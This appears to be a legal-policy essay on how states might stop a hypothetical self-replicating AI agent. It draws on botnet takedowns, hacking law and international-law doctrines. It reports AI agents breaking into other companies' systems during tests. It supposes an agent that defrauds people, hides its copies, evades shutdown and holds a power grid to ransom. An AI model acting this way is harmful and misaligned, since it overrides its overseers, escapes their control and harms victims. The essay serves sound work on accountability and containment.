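The question came before the International Court of Justice in the *Arrest Warrant* case. In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that had allegedly encouraged attacks on Tutsis. Yerodia was not in Belgium, and the alleged crimes had no connection to it. In 2002 the court ruled against Belgium because a serving foreign minister is immune from foreign criminal courts. Congo had dropped its argument about universal jurisdiction by then, so the court did not decide that question.

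Several judges gave their views anyway. The court's president, Gilbert Guillaume, wrote that international law does not allow universal jurisdiction over an absent suspect. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal found no rule against it but wanted safeguards, such as first offering the case to the suspect's home state.

Convicting the releaser in their absence could still support an international arrest notice and make it risky for them to travel. But it would not affect the copies, and many states refuse to extradite someone who was convicted without a chance to defend themselves.

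### Schnader's proposal

In *Mal-Who?* (2019), the American lawyer Jonathan Schnader proposed universal jurisdiction over software itself. Schnader imagined an AI program that spreads across many machines, attacks computer systems and takes orders from nobody. Investigators could not trace it to a person, and they could not blame a government either, because international law would require clear proof that the government had controlled the program.

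Schnader would require the registration of every AI system. If a malicious program was unregistered and nobody could trace it to a person or state, any state could destroy it. The purpose of this universal jurisdiction is to "summarily execute" the program, "not necessarily to prosecute." A state could erase or corrupt the code wherever it ran, but could not destroy another country's computers.

Dropping the trial makes sense, because a program cannot be a defendant. But Schnader's rule also drops the safeguards that piracy law gives seized property. Under Article 105, a court decides what happens to a seized ship, and under Article 106, a state that seized it without adequate grounds must compensate the flag state. Without these safeguards, a government could delete a rival's program and then report that it had found no owner.

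One clear advantage of the rule is that a government that secretly ran such a program would have to either admit to it or let other states destroy it without being able to complain.

The main difficulty is where the program runs. Schnader justifies the proposal by treating cyberspace as a "global commons" outside every state's territory, but concedes that the comparison with the high seas fails in many ways. It fails here because copy C runs in its host state's territory. Even if another state spared the machine and only deleted files on it, it would still need the host state's permission under the *Lotus* judgment, because deleting files is a use of power.

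States could give that permission in advance by treaty. This would help most with copy D, because police could act before they knew which member state it was in. But copy C's host state would probably not join. Schnader thinks any such agreement is unlikely, because states cannot agree even on basic rules for malicious activity online. The treaty would work only because its members had consented, so calling it universal jurisdiction would add nothing.

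### Can hacking law reach developers?

A person can be a defendant, and the state where they live or where their victims lost money usually already has jurisdiction. Prosecutors must then show that the person committed a crime. In the United States, this became a subject of public debate after several companies admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

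The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. For that reason, Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

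Others think the companies can no longer claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Bailey's reading fits the statute better. A company may know that its models sometimes hack, but not know or want a particular test to end in a break-in. Parts of the CFAA punish people who cause damage recklessly, but only if they intended the unauthorised access. Ohm's comparison with an employee shows how serious the conduct was, but a court can examine an employee's own intentions.

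The US government has shown little interest in prosecuting the companies. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes, but not punish those whose lawful product a criminal later altered. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law (Jamaica Gleaner, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

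Civil claims look more promising because they need less proof. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who doubts that a criminal case would succeed. But he thinks later victims will find it easier to show that a company should have foreseen a break-in. Another law professor, Matthew Tokson, says some people want AI companies to pay for such damage even if they took reasonable care. Hugging Face, the best-placed claimant, said in the summer that it would not sue for now.

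A civil claim is useful only if the defendant can pay, so it would achieve little against the bankrupt company that built the agent with four copies. Victims might try to sue the company's former directors personally.

### Is it a crime to release an agent that nobody can stop?

People who release an ownerless agent on purpose are in a different position from OpenAI, which was trying to keep its agents inside a test environment. If they designed the agent to steal, they have probably committed fraud or hacking through it, and Patel's description would cover them. The case against them is much weaker if they released it to do honest bookkeeping and it later began committing fraud.

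The nearest precedent is a program that copied itself from computer to computer, released in November 1988 by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. It was supposed to spread quietly and reveal security flaws, but it multiplied much faster than Morris expected and crashed machines across the United States. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but they were too late to do much good.

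A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and he received probation, community service and a fine of about 10,000 dollars. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without permission but not that he intended any damage. Losing control of the program was therefore no defence. But the crime was entering computers without permission, which someone who starts an agent on a properly rented server has not done.

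British law goes further on recklessness. Since 2015, a person who knowingly commits an unauthorised act on a computer and recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage can go to prison for up to 14 years, or for life in the worst cases, even if the damage never happens. But the law still requires an unauthorised act, so it has the same gap.

No country appears to have made it a crime just to release an agent that nobody can stop, but general laws would cover some cases. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, prosecutors in many countries could consider a manslaughter charge against whoever released it. They would have to prove that this person was grossly careless and that the release caused the deaths, which would be difficult if the agent had run harmlessly for three years while changing its own methods.

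A legislature could avoid that difficulty by punishing the release itself, as it punishes drunk driving whether or not anyone gets hurt. The offence might cover anyone who knowingly starts an agent that can fund and copy itself, without keeping a working way to stop it. That would include the wealthy enthusiasts who told Dean Ball they plan to release swarms of agents, but not a developer whose safeguards failed unexpectedly.

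### A duty to extradite or prosecute

Even with such an offence, a releaser could move to a country with no interest in the case. Universal jurisdiction would allow that country to prosecute but would not require it to.

Some treaties require a member state with a suspect on its territory to either extradite the suspect or give the case to its own prosecutors. States adopted this rule for aircraft hijacking in 1970, for torture in 1984 and, in the SUA Convention, for attacks on ships, whether or not they count as piracy.

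The duty to prosecute or extradite can lead to a trial, though slowly. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal since 1990. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005, but Senegal neither extradited him nor tried him. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that the torture convention required Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

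This kind of duty would probably do more about releasers than universal jurisdiction would. It falls on the state where the suspect is, so governments cannot all wait for each other to act. That state's police can also make the arrest, and another treaty member can take the state to court if the treaty allows.

Under the Budapest Convention of 2001, the existing cybercrime treaty, a state must consider prosecuting someone at home if it refuses to extradite them because they are its citizen or because it claims jurisdiction itself. But the crimes the convention covers, such as hacking and computer fraud, require intent. It would not cover a person who released an agent for a lawful purpose and lost control of it, so states would first have to agree on a new offence.

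Such a treaty also could not bind a state that refused to join, and copy C's host state might well refuse. But under the treaty, a releaser would have few safe places to live. If police caught a releaser, the threat of prison could also help them find the copies, because the person who built the agent may know how it hides copy D and where it keeps the key to its wallet.

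## May police disable copies on machines in other countries?

A captured releaser might tell the police how to reach copy D, but its machine may be in another country. Police already face this problem with *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely through malicious software (malware). They have removed malware from thousands of computers at once, many of them abroad. These operations are the closest working precedent for stopping an agent with many copies, but little international law supports them.

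### How a takedown works

Suppose a dentist in Porto opens an infected email attachment. Malware installs itself on her computer and contacts a *control server* in Amsterdam every few minutes for instructions. It might send spam one day and install ransomware the next, locking her files until she pays. Thousands of other computers contact the same server.

Investigators first identify the servers that control the network, which can take months. On an agreed day, police in each country seize the servers there. They also take over the domain names that the malware uses, so that the dentist's computer contacts a police server instead of the criminals' server. The criminals have now lost control, but the malware is still on her computer. Police can ask her internet provider to warn her, or use the malware's own command channel to make her computer delete it.

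Seizing a server in Amsterdam is ordinary work for the Dutch police, but changing the dentist's computer is legally harder because it is in Portugal and its owner has done nothing wrong.

| Operation | States that acted | Machines | Did the network return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | US, Canada, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK, with help from Lithuania, Sweden and Ukraine | About 1.6 million infected, over 45,000 of them in the US | Yes, in November 2021 |
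| Qakbot, August 2023 | US, France, Germany, Netherlands, UK, Romania, Latvia | Over 700,000 infected, over 200,000 of them in the US | Yes, by December 2023 |
| PlugX, 2024 to January 2025 | France, US and others | About 4,258 cleaned in the US; commands sent to 5,539 addresses in the French-led part | It survives on USB drives |
| Endgame, since May 2024 | Germany, Netherlands, France, Denmark, UK, US, Canada and others | 14,971 websites and 2,488 computers cleaned in June 2026 | Several of its targets did |

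### Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet spread by spam email and gave other criminals a way into the computers it infected. The US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how police outside the United States replaced the malware on its servers with a file of their own. They did this only on servers in their own territory, but infected computers in other countries automatically downloaded updates from those servers, so they would download the police file too. The file cut those computers off from the criminals. German police uninstalled the remaining infections that April, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

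Each police force could argue that it had used its national powers only on servers at home, and that the foreign computers had contacted those servers. This argument is weak because the police wrote the file to run on computers abroad. TechTarget quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which saw a "thorniness" in police sending code through a botnet. The FBI handled one group of foreign machines more conventionally, by telling authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised addresses at hosting companies there.

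In the Qakbot case, the FBI sent the command itself. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to instruct infected computers "in the United States and elsewhere" to download an uninstaller, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption*. The legal basis was an American search warrant. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023) lists separate warrant applications for the uninstaller, the American servers and the criminals' cryptocurrency.

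An American warrant does not replace Portugal's consent to police disabling copies on machines in Portugal. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) lists infections in 230 countries and territories over four years, based on the criminals' database, but the US Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* names only seven participating states. Most of the other governments probably never agreed to the deletions, though none appears to have protested publicly.

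### PlugX and country-by-country consent

PlugX is spying software that spreads on USB drives. According to American court documents, the Chinese government paid a hacking group to develop the version that police removed. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over one of its control servers and found that it could use the malware's own delete command to remove it from infected computers. SecurityWeek reported that Sekoia, worried about the legal implications, asked the authorities in each affected country to decide whether to do so.

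Sekoia then built a website where officials could select networks in their own country and start removing the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections, 22 were interested in removing them, and ten went ahead, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says the warrants covered only computers in the country.

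This method respected the *Lotus* rule, since each state authorised only what happened on its own territory. But it was slow and left many machines infected. The American part alone took about five months. Sekoia had seen up to 100,000 infected addresses a day, and most of the countries that asked for data never sent the command.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of takedowns that Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, have supported since 2024. National authorities use their own laws against servers in their own countries. In the first phase, police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people, Fortune (2024) reported. The phase in November 2025 removed more than 1,025 servers, according to SC Media. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that another phase in June 2026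 disabled 326 servers and 142 domain names.

Police also cleaned other people's machines in June. One target was SocGholish, malware that hid on ordinary websites, such as restaurant sites, and showed visitors fake browser updates. The Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* reports that Dutch officers removed it from 14,971 sites, but does not give a legal basis or the sites' locations. The Canadian police, the RCMP (2026), announced a "mass disinfection of 2,488 computers worldwide".

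Many of Endgame's targets have come back. Police hit the malware Bumblebee in 2024 and again in May 2025, when they also targeted the revived Qakbot and Trickbot, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, another target that May, had resurfaced by November. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* expected less SocGholish activity but could not tell how quickly its operators would adapt. Takedowns usually disrupt their targets for a few months, so police have to keep repeating them.

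### Microsoft's suits against unnamed defendants

A company can take action against a botnet in civil court without waiting for police. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly sued botnet operators as "John Does", the American name for unidentified defendants, usually under hacking and trademark law. A judge can grant an urgent order before the defendants hear of the case, and American domain companies then have to hand over or block the domain names the botnet uses.

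In June 2026 Microsoft sued John Does 1 to 5 in Florida over the malware StealC and Amadey. The court let Microsoft serve the defendants electronically (Microsoft's public notice *Amadey-StealC*, 2026). Microsoft targeted more than 200 domain names and internet addresses through court orders, seizures and requests to hosts (Microsoft, *StealC and Amadey*, 2026). Police in other countries helped to seize StealC domains outside the United States (Shadowserver, *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*, 2026).

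These suits can disrupt a network quickly, but the defendants can also rebuild it quickly. A Georgia court helped Microsoft take down about 2,300 domains of the password-stealing program Lumma in May 2025, and researchers saw it active again within weeks. Trickbot's operators rebuilt their network about four weeks after Microsoft's action in October 2020. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* attributes the recovery partly to a backup system that looked up server addresses on a blockchain, which the authorities could not take over.

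A victim of the four-copy agent could sue an unknown releaser in the same way, if the releaser broke the law. Microsoft's case against RedVDS, a service that rented out virtual machines to fraudsters, is the closest model. Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure* calls it the company's first major civil action of this kind outside the United States. A similar case could remove the hosts that an agent tends to use, but only where a court has power over them.

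### Warrants for machines in unknown places

Some countries have changed their laws so that police can access a machine without knowing where it is. The United States changed its law after a 2015 case in which the FBI took over Playpen, a child-abuse website whose visitors hid their locations. The FBI used one warrant, issued by a judge in Virginia, to send visitors' computers software that reported their real internet addresses. The software reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Several courts later decided that the judge had no power to authorise searches outside the local court district.

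Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let judges issue warrants to search machines remotely outside their own district if someone has used technology to conceal the machine's location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying, and prosecutors treat deleting malware as a seizure. While the rule was a draft, the Justice Department conceded that a warrant would have no effect on a machine that turned out to be outside the United States, though it might help show that the search was reasonable.

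Copy D fits the first situation if it hides its location. The second covers an agent that breaks into computers and damages them, but not one that rents them honestly.

Australia's 2021 *data disruption warrant* comes closer to a power to disable an agent. It lets federal investigators add, alter or delete data to frustrate a serious crime, even if they never charge anyone. If the data is in a known foreign country, an official there must agree. Investigators don't need foreign consent if they work from Australia and cannot reasonably determine where the data is. Parliament set the power to expire after five years, so it needed renewal by September 2026. The warrant also depends on an offence, and a court might doubt that a fraud no human intended counts as one.

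Since 2019, Dutch police have been able to enter computers secretly and make data on them inaccessible, with a judge's approval. According to the Dutch report *Onderzoek in een geautomatiseerd werk*, a prosecutor who knows the data is abroad, or does not know where it is, must say so in the order. The prosecutor and the judge must then weigh the intrusion on another state. If the country is known, police should normally ask it for help, though a memorandum to the lower house of parliament allows for exceptional circumstances.

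Dutch police risk little in court if they breach another state's sovereignty. The Dutch supreme court has held that such a breach is in principle irrelevant to the case against a suspect, because the rule against it protects the state, not the suspect. But the main version of the power applies only to a computer that a suspect uses, which is a serious obstacle when the user is a program. Separate versions for organised crime and terrorism do not have this requirement.

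The power is also slow and uncertain in practice. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of its uses produce nothing relevant and that requests for help from other countries often take a long time.

### Does remote action breach another state's sovereignty?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies the *Lotus* rule to computers. Under its Rule 11, a state may enforce its law abroad only if international law specifically gives it that authority or the foreign government consents. In the manual's botnet example, police who take over a control server in another country without consent breach that country's sovereignty, even if they only want evidence. The manual is not binding, but many governments use it as a starting point.

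Governments disagree more generally about when remote action on computers in another state is unlawful. France said in 2019 that a state which penetrates French computer systems may breach French sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union went further and called any unauthorised access to computers in another state unlawful, however little harm it does. Britain's attorney general accepted in 2018 that states may not coerce each other, for example by manipulating an election, but he saw no separate rule against hacking that infringes sovereignty without coercion.

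The manual has the better argument on takedowns. On the British view, deleting one fraudulent program in another country might break no rule, but the debate over that view is mostly about spying and sabotage. The ban on police work abroad is older and more widely accepted, and a police force that deletes a program under a court warrant is plainly enforcing the law.

Practice is more permissive. The law professors Orin Kerr and Sean Murphy argued in 2017 that fears of diplomatic conflict over such searches were exaggerated. Governments' silence after the Qakbot operation supports their view, but a government is unlikely to complain when someone removes malware from its citizens' computers.

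Russia did complain in an earlier case. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job offer, recorded their passwords and copied files from their computers in Russia. An American court admitted the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case for hacking against one of the FBI agents. An officer who disables a copy in another country could face a criminal case there too, especially if that country finds the AI agent useful.

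### What the cybercrime treaties allow

No cybercrime treaty lets police in one country shut down a program in another. The treaties mainly help police collect and preserve evidence, and they leave removal to the state where the machine is.

The oldest, the Budapest Convention, had 82 members by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Article 32 lets police obtain data in another member state without asking its government only if the data is open to the public or someone with the right to disclose it consents. *Onderzoek in een geautomatiseerd werk* recounts that negotiators could not agree on a broader rule, and that police in several countries now go further anyway. If the firm hosting copy B had the right to disclose the copy's files, Article 32 would let foreign police obtain them with the firm's consent, but not delete them.

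The convention requires each member to let its authorities seize computer data in its own territory and make it inaccessible or remove it. Members can ask each other to carry out searches and seizures, and each has a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. A host state could therefore remove a copy at another member's request, if its own law gives it a way to do so.

The convention's Second Additional Protocol concerns evidence. It would let investigators ask service providers abroad directly for customers' details, and speed up cooperation in emergencies. It opened for signature in May 2022, and 51 states had signed by July 2025, according to CADE's *Norway signs Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. In April 2026, Costa Rica became the fourth state to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe's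 *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*.

The UN General Assembly adopted a rival treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, counted 74 signatures in March but only one ratification, by Qatar. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, still considered the treaty untested in late November. Governments had failed in January to agree on rules for meetings of the treaty's members.

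Under the UN cybercrime convention, a state could ask another to confiscate equipment used in crimes, which might include a server. But the convention's article on sovereignty bars states from using it to do police work on another state's territory. Governments will discuss a possible protocol in January 2027. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, considers this another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

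### Removing copies B and D

Copy B's government wants the agent stopped, so other states can get its consent. On the model of the PlugX website, foreign specialists could find the machine and prepare the shutdown, and local officials could decide whether to go ahead. This would largely make up for the police's lack of training.

Consent would not make up for the lack of a statute, because a government can consent to a foreign operation under international law and still have no power under its own law to approve one. The simplest solution is for its officials to take the foreign specialists' evidence to the hosting firm and ask it to close the account voluntarily. If the firm refuses and the country's criminal procedure covers data, a local judge might be able to order the seizure of the copy's files as tools of a crime.

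For copy D, police could first try to learn the machine's real address, as the FBI did with Playpen. They might pose as a client of the agent's translation business and send it a document that contacts a police server when the copy opens it. This could itself count as police work in another country, but it does far less damage than deletion, and the police would learn which government to ask. If they delete the copy first, they may never learn whose territory they acted in or whether the machine was running something else important.

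However, a request may take weeks, and copy D may notice the trick and move. Australian and Dutch law would let officers act while the location is still unknown, but could require the foreign state's agreement once they know it. That would give police in a hurry a reason not to search thoroughly for the machine. A better rule, which no cybercrime treaty contains, would make police try to locate the machine first and let them disable the copy without consent only if waiting would probably cause serious harm. They would then have to notify the host state as soon as they identified it.

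### How an agent differs from a botnet

Emotet was vulnerable because infected computers ran whatever file its servers supplied. The four copies may have no central server, but that alone would not protect them from the police. In 2014 police and researchers disrupted Gameover Zeus, a botnet whose computers passed instructions to one another, by feeding those computers false lists of contacts. However, the researchers had time to study the software because its human operators updated it only occasionally. A capable agent might rewrite its code within a day, and it could refuse a command that looked suspicious.

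The agent's copies also run on machines that it pays for. The owner of a hijacked computer never agreed to run the malware and usually wants it gone, so few people object when police delete it. A hosting company has a contract with its customer and may have promised to keep the service running, but police can telephone the company, and its staff can stop a copy without any hacking. The botnet precedent fits better when an agent has secretly installed itself on household devices, because their owners are in the same position as the dentist in Porto.

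Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. German police uninstalled Emotet about three months after the main raid, and the malware could do nothing in the meantime because it had lost contact with its operators. An agent has no operators, so if copy A went offline on Monday, the others could open new accounts and move their money that afternoon. Police would have to act against every copy within minutes, so they would need to find all four in advance and get any necessary permissions without alerting the agent. AI may help the authorities too, and Microsoft has used it to scale up its work against StealC, but it cannot make a foreign government answer a request.

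Arrests would not help much either. Authorities issued 20 international arrest warrants in Endgame's second phase, and an arrest can stop a botnet's operators from rebuilding it. But an ownerless agent's surviving copies rebuild it themselves. If police stopped copies A, B and D in the same minute, copy C would still have the wallet, and it would still be running in a country whose government refuses every request to shut it down.

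## What may a state do when the host state will not act?

Suppose that Portugal, where some of the agent's victims live, has traced copy C to one hosting firm, and that the host state has refused three requests to shut it down. The *Lotus* rule still bars Portuguese police from disabling the copy themselves. International law gives Portugal some ways to pressure the host state and, in rare emergencies, an excuse for acting without its consent, though the options that permit more are harder to justify.

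### The Corfu Channel judgment

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, yet it had warned nobody. The court ruled that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty *due diligence*.

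The duty suits an ownerless agent because the victim does not have to identify a culprit. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know about the danger and have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm. Copy C's host state meets both, since Portugal has told it about the copy and it could make the hosting firm close the account. Copy D's host state has not breached the duty if it doesn't know the copy is there. Copy B's host state knows, but it has no suitable statute and no trained police, and governments that accept the duty usually adjust it to what a state can do.

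Some governments have described cases much like copy C. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions from the centre behind the *Tallinn Manual*, includes a Dutch example in which someone attacks the Netherlands through servers in another country. The Dutch government says it may ask that country to shut the servers down, whether or not any state is behind the attack. In an Austrian example, a state breaches its duty of due diligence by refusing to investigate after it is warned about a ransomware gang on its territory.

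Portugal may have more trouble showing that the duty covers this harm. The duty protects the rights of other states, but copy C has robbed private savers. Portugal could cite the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941 and held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged private land in the United States. Many governments also say that the consequences must be serious. Denmark excludes mere inconvenience and minor disruption, and a few hundred false invoices might not amount to much more. Portugal would have a far better claim if copy C locked a hospital's files for ransom.

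Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. The table draws on CCDCOE's collection and a position paper that Slovenia published after the most recent UN talks on the subject ended in 2025.

| View of due diligence in cyberspace | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Binding duty | Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland, African Union |
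| No binding duty established | Israel, New Zealand (in 2020), United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided, or unclear from the wording | Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

The gap between states' positions is narrower in practice than it looks. The US government has found too little evidence of a general legal duty to act, but it also says a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful activity on its territory. Britain regards such steps as good behaviour that the law does not require. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) reports that the UN talks, which began in 2021, could not settle whether the duty is binding or what exactly it requires. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that writes down and develops international rules, has now taken up the question. UNIDIR notes that the first report, from April 2026, acknowledged the lack of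 clarity.

Even if the host state had a binding duty to act, Portugal would have only a claim against it and no right to enter its territory. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure them as evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Portugal could demand action and seek compensation from the host state, but the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Even if Portugal won, it might wait decades for payment. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain about 844,000 pounds, and the two governments did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

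### Countermeasures

Portugal can begin with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling the host state's diplomats. Slovenia also counts limiting another state's access to servers in Slovenia as such an act.

A *countermeasure* goes further, because the injured state breaks an obligation it would normally owe the host state. Portugal might, for example, stop honouring an aviation agreement with the host state until copy C is offline. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of the conditions for countermeasures. It is not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of it as customary law.

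Portugal may take a countermeasure only if the host state has breached an obligation to it. The countermeasure must be directed at that state and meant to make it comply. Portugal must normally first call on the state to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it can skip some of these steps in urgent cases. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examines how these requirements apply to computer operations.

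The agent is not an organ of any state, so its fraud cannot itself be a state's breach of international law. Portugal would have to rely on the host state's failure to act, which is a breach only if due diligence is a binding obligation. Denmark and Switzerland say that such a failure can justify countermeasures. On its present view of due diligence, Britain would have no breach to respond to unless a treaty required the host state to help.

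Portugal might justify disabling copy C as a countermeasure. Doing so would suspend its duty to respect the host state's territory, which is the kind of obligation a countermeasure can set aside. But a countermeasure is supposed to push the other state into complying, and if Portugal deletes the copy, the host state has nothing left to do. Deletion is also hard to reverse. Portugal would have a better argument if it froze the copy, kept its files intact and offered to give the host state control of them as soon as that state agreed to act.

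In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment, the International Court of Justice ruled against a countermeasure because it was disproportionate. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory so that it could run its part alone. The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty, but held that this did not justify taking control of a shared river. A Portuguese operation that knocked out the hosting firm's whole data centre to stop one account would probably be unlawful for the same reason.

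Portugal might also be too small to put much pressure on the host state, and it is unsettled whether a larger ally could take countermeasures on its behalf. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that allies may do this, and France took the opposite view later that year. *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue 2025) finds that Estonia's argument and the positions that followed have revived interest in the question. A host state that profits from copy C may also tolerate a great deal of pressure, and the agent can keep working throughout the dispute.

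### Necessity and Article 25

*Necessity* excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril. It matters for ownerless agents because it does not require a wrongdoer. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* explains that a state can invoke it against a danger that no state caused, and that it can excuse violating the rights of a state that did nothing wrong. Portugal could therefore rely on necessity even if due diligence is not binding, and also against copy D, whose host state may know nothing about the agent.

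Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state that pleads necessity has to satisfy five conditions:

1. An essential interest of the state is at stake.
2. The peril to it is grave and imminent.
3. The act is the only way to protect that interest.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
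5. The state has not contributed to the emergency, and the obligation it breaks does not itself rule out the plea.

Hungary failed to meet several of these conditions in the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case. It argued that it had to stop work in 1989 because the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. The court accepted that protecting the environment can be an essential interest, and that a danger can be imminent even if the harm is years away, as long as the harm is certain enough. But the dangers Hungary feared were still uncertain in 1989, and it could have protected the water in other ways, such as by treating it. Hungary had also helped create the situation by signing the treaty and at one point asking to speed up the work.

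Later cases show that it is hard to predict whether a plea of necessity will succeed. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors sued over its emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. One arbitration tribunal rejected the plea in 2005, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. Another tribunal accepted it the next year in a case about much the same events.

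Governments have become more willing to discuss necessity in connection with computers. CCDCOE lists eight, and Slovenia has since joined them. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and banking as essential interests. It says the damage need not be physical and gives the near-total loss of the internet as an example, but it excludes mere inconvenience. Slovenia adds food supplies, rail traffic and the payment of social benefits. Germany says a state may act before it knows where an operation came from, though it should keep trying to find out. The Czech Republic would judge the danger by the evidence reasonably available at the time.

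Norway's example comes closest to copy C. If someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, Norway thinks the injured state may disrupt that operation under certain conditions, even though doing so violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway assumes that the operation breaks international law, which usually means a state is behind it. Article 25 contains no such requirement, so the same reasoning can extend to an agent that acts for nobody.

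### Would disabling copy C pass?

As long as copy C only sends false invoices, Portugal's plea fails. A sound banking system is an essential interest, but some savers' losses do not endanger it. Portugal can also protect people in other ways, such as by warning them, asking banks to block payments and asking a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's wallet. It cannot reject these just because they cost more or work less well.

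Suppose instead that copy C has broken into the control systems of Portugal's electricity grid. It threatens to black out the country at midnight unless the grid company pays a ransom, and a short blackout that afternoon shows that it can. Portugal now has an essential interest at stake, and the danger is grave and imminent.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Engineers might be able to disconnect the control systems from the internet and run the grid by hand, or Portuguese network companies might block all traffic from copy C's host. Either would be lawful because it would happen inside Portugal. Portugal would have to show that neither could work before midnight. This might be the case if copy C had left programs on the grid company's computers that would cause the blackout if copy C stopped sending them a signal. Disabling copy C would then trigger the blackout, so Portugal would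 need to take over the signal first.

The other copies create a problem that Hungary did not have. If copies A, B and D also hold the passwords to the grid, disabling copy C does not protect anyone, so it can hardly be the only way to protect the grid. Necessity is therefore a better argument for disabling the last copy with access than for disabling the first. Portugal should get copies A and B removed with their host states' help before it acts against copy C, or do both within the same few minutes.

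The fourth condition depends on what else the machine does. Shutting down one rented account would barely affect the host state, but the plea might fail if the same server also ran that country's ambulance service. Portugal would need to know about such other uses before acting, which is another reason to freeze a single program instead of wrecking the machine. It might have no way to find out what else the machine running copy D does.

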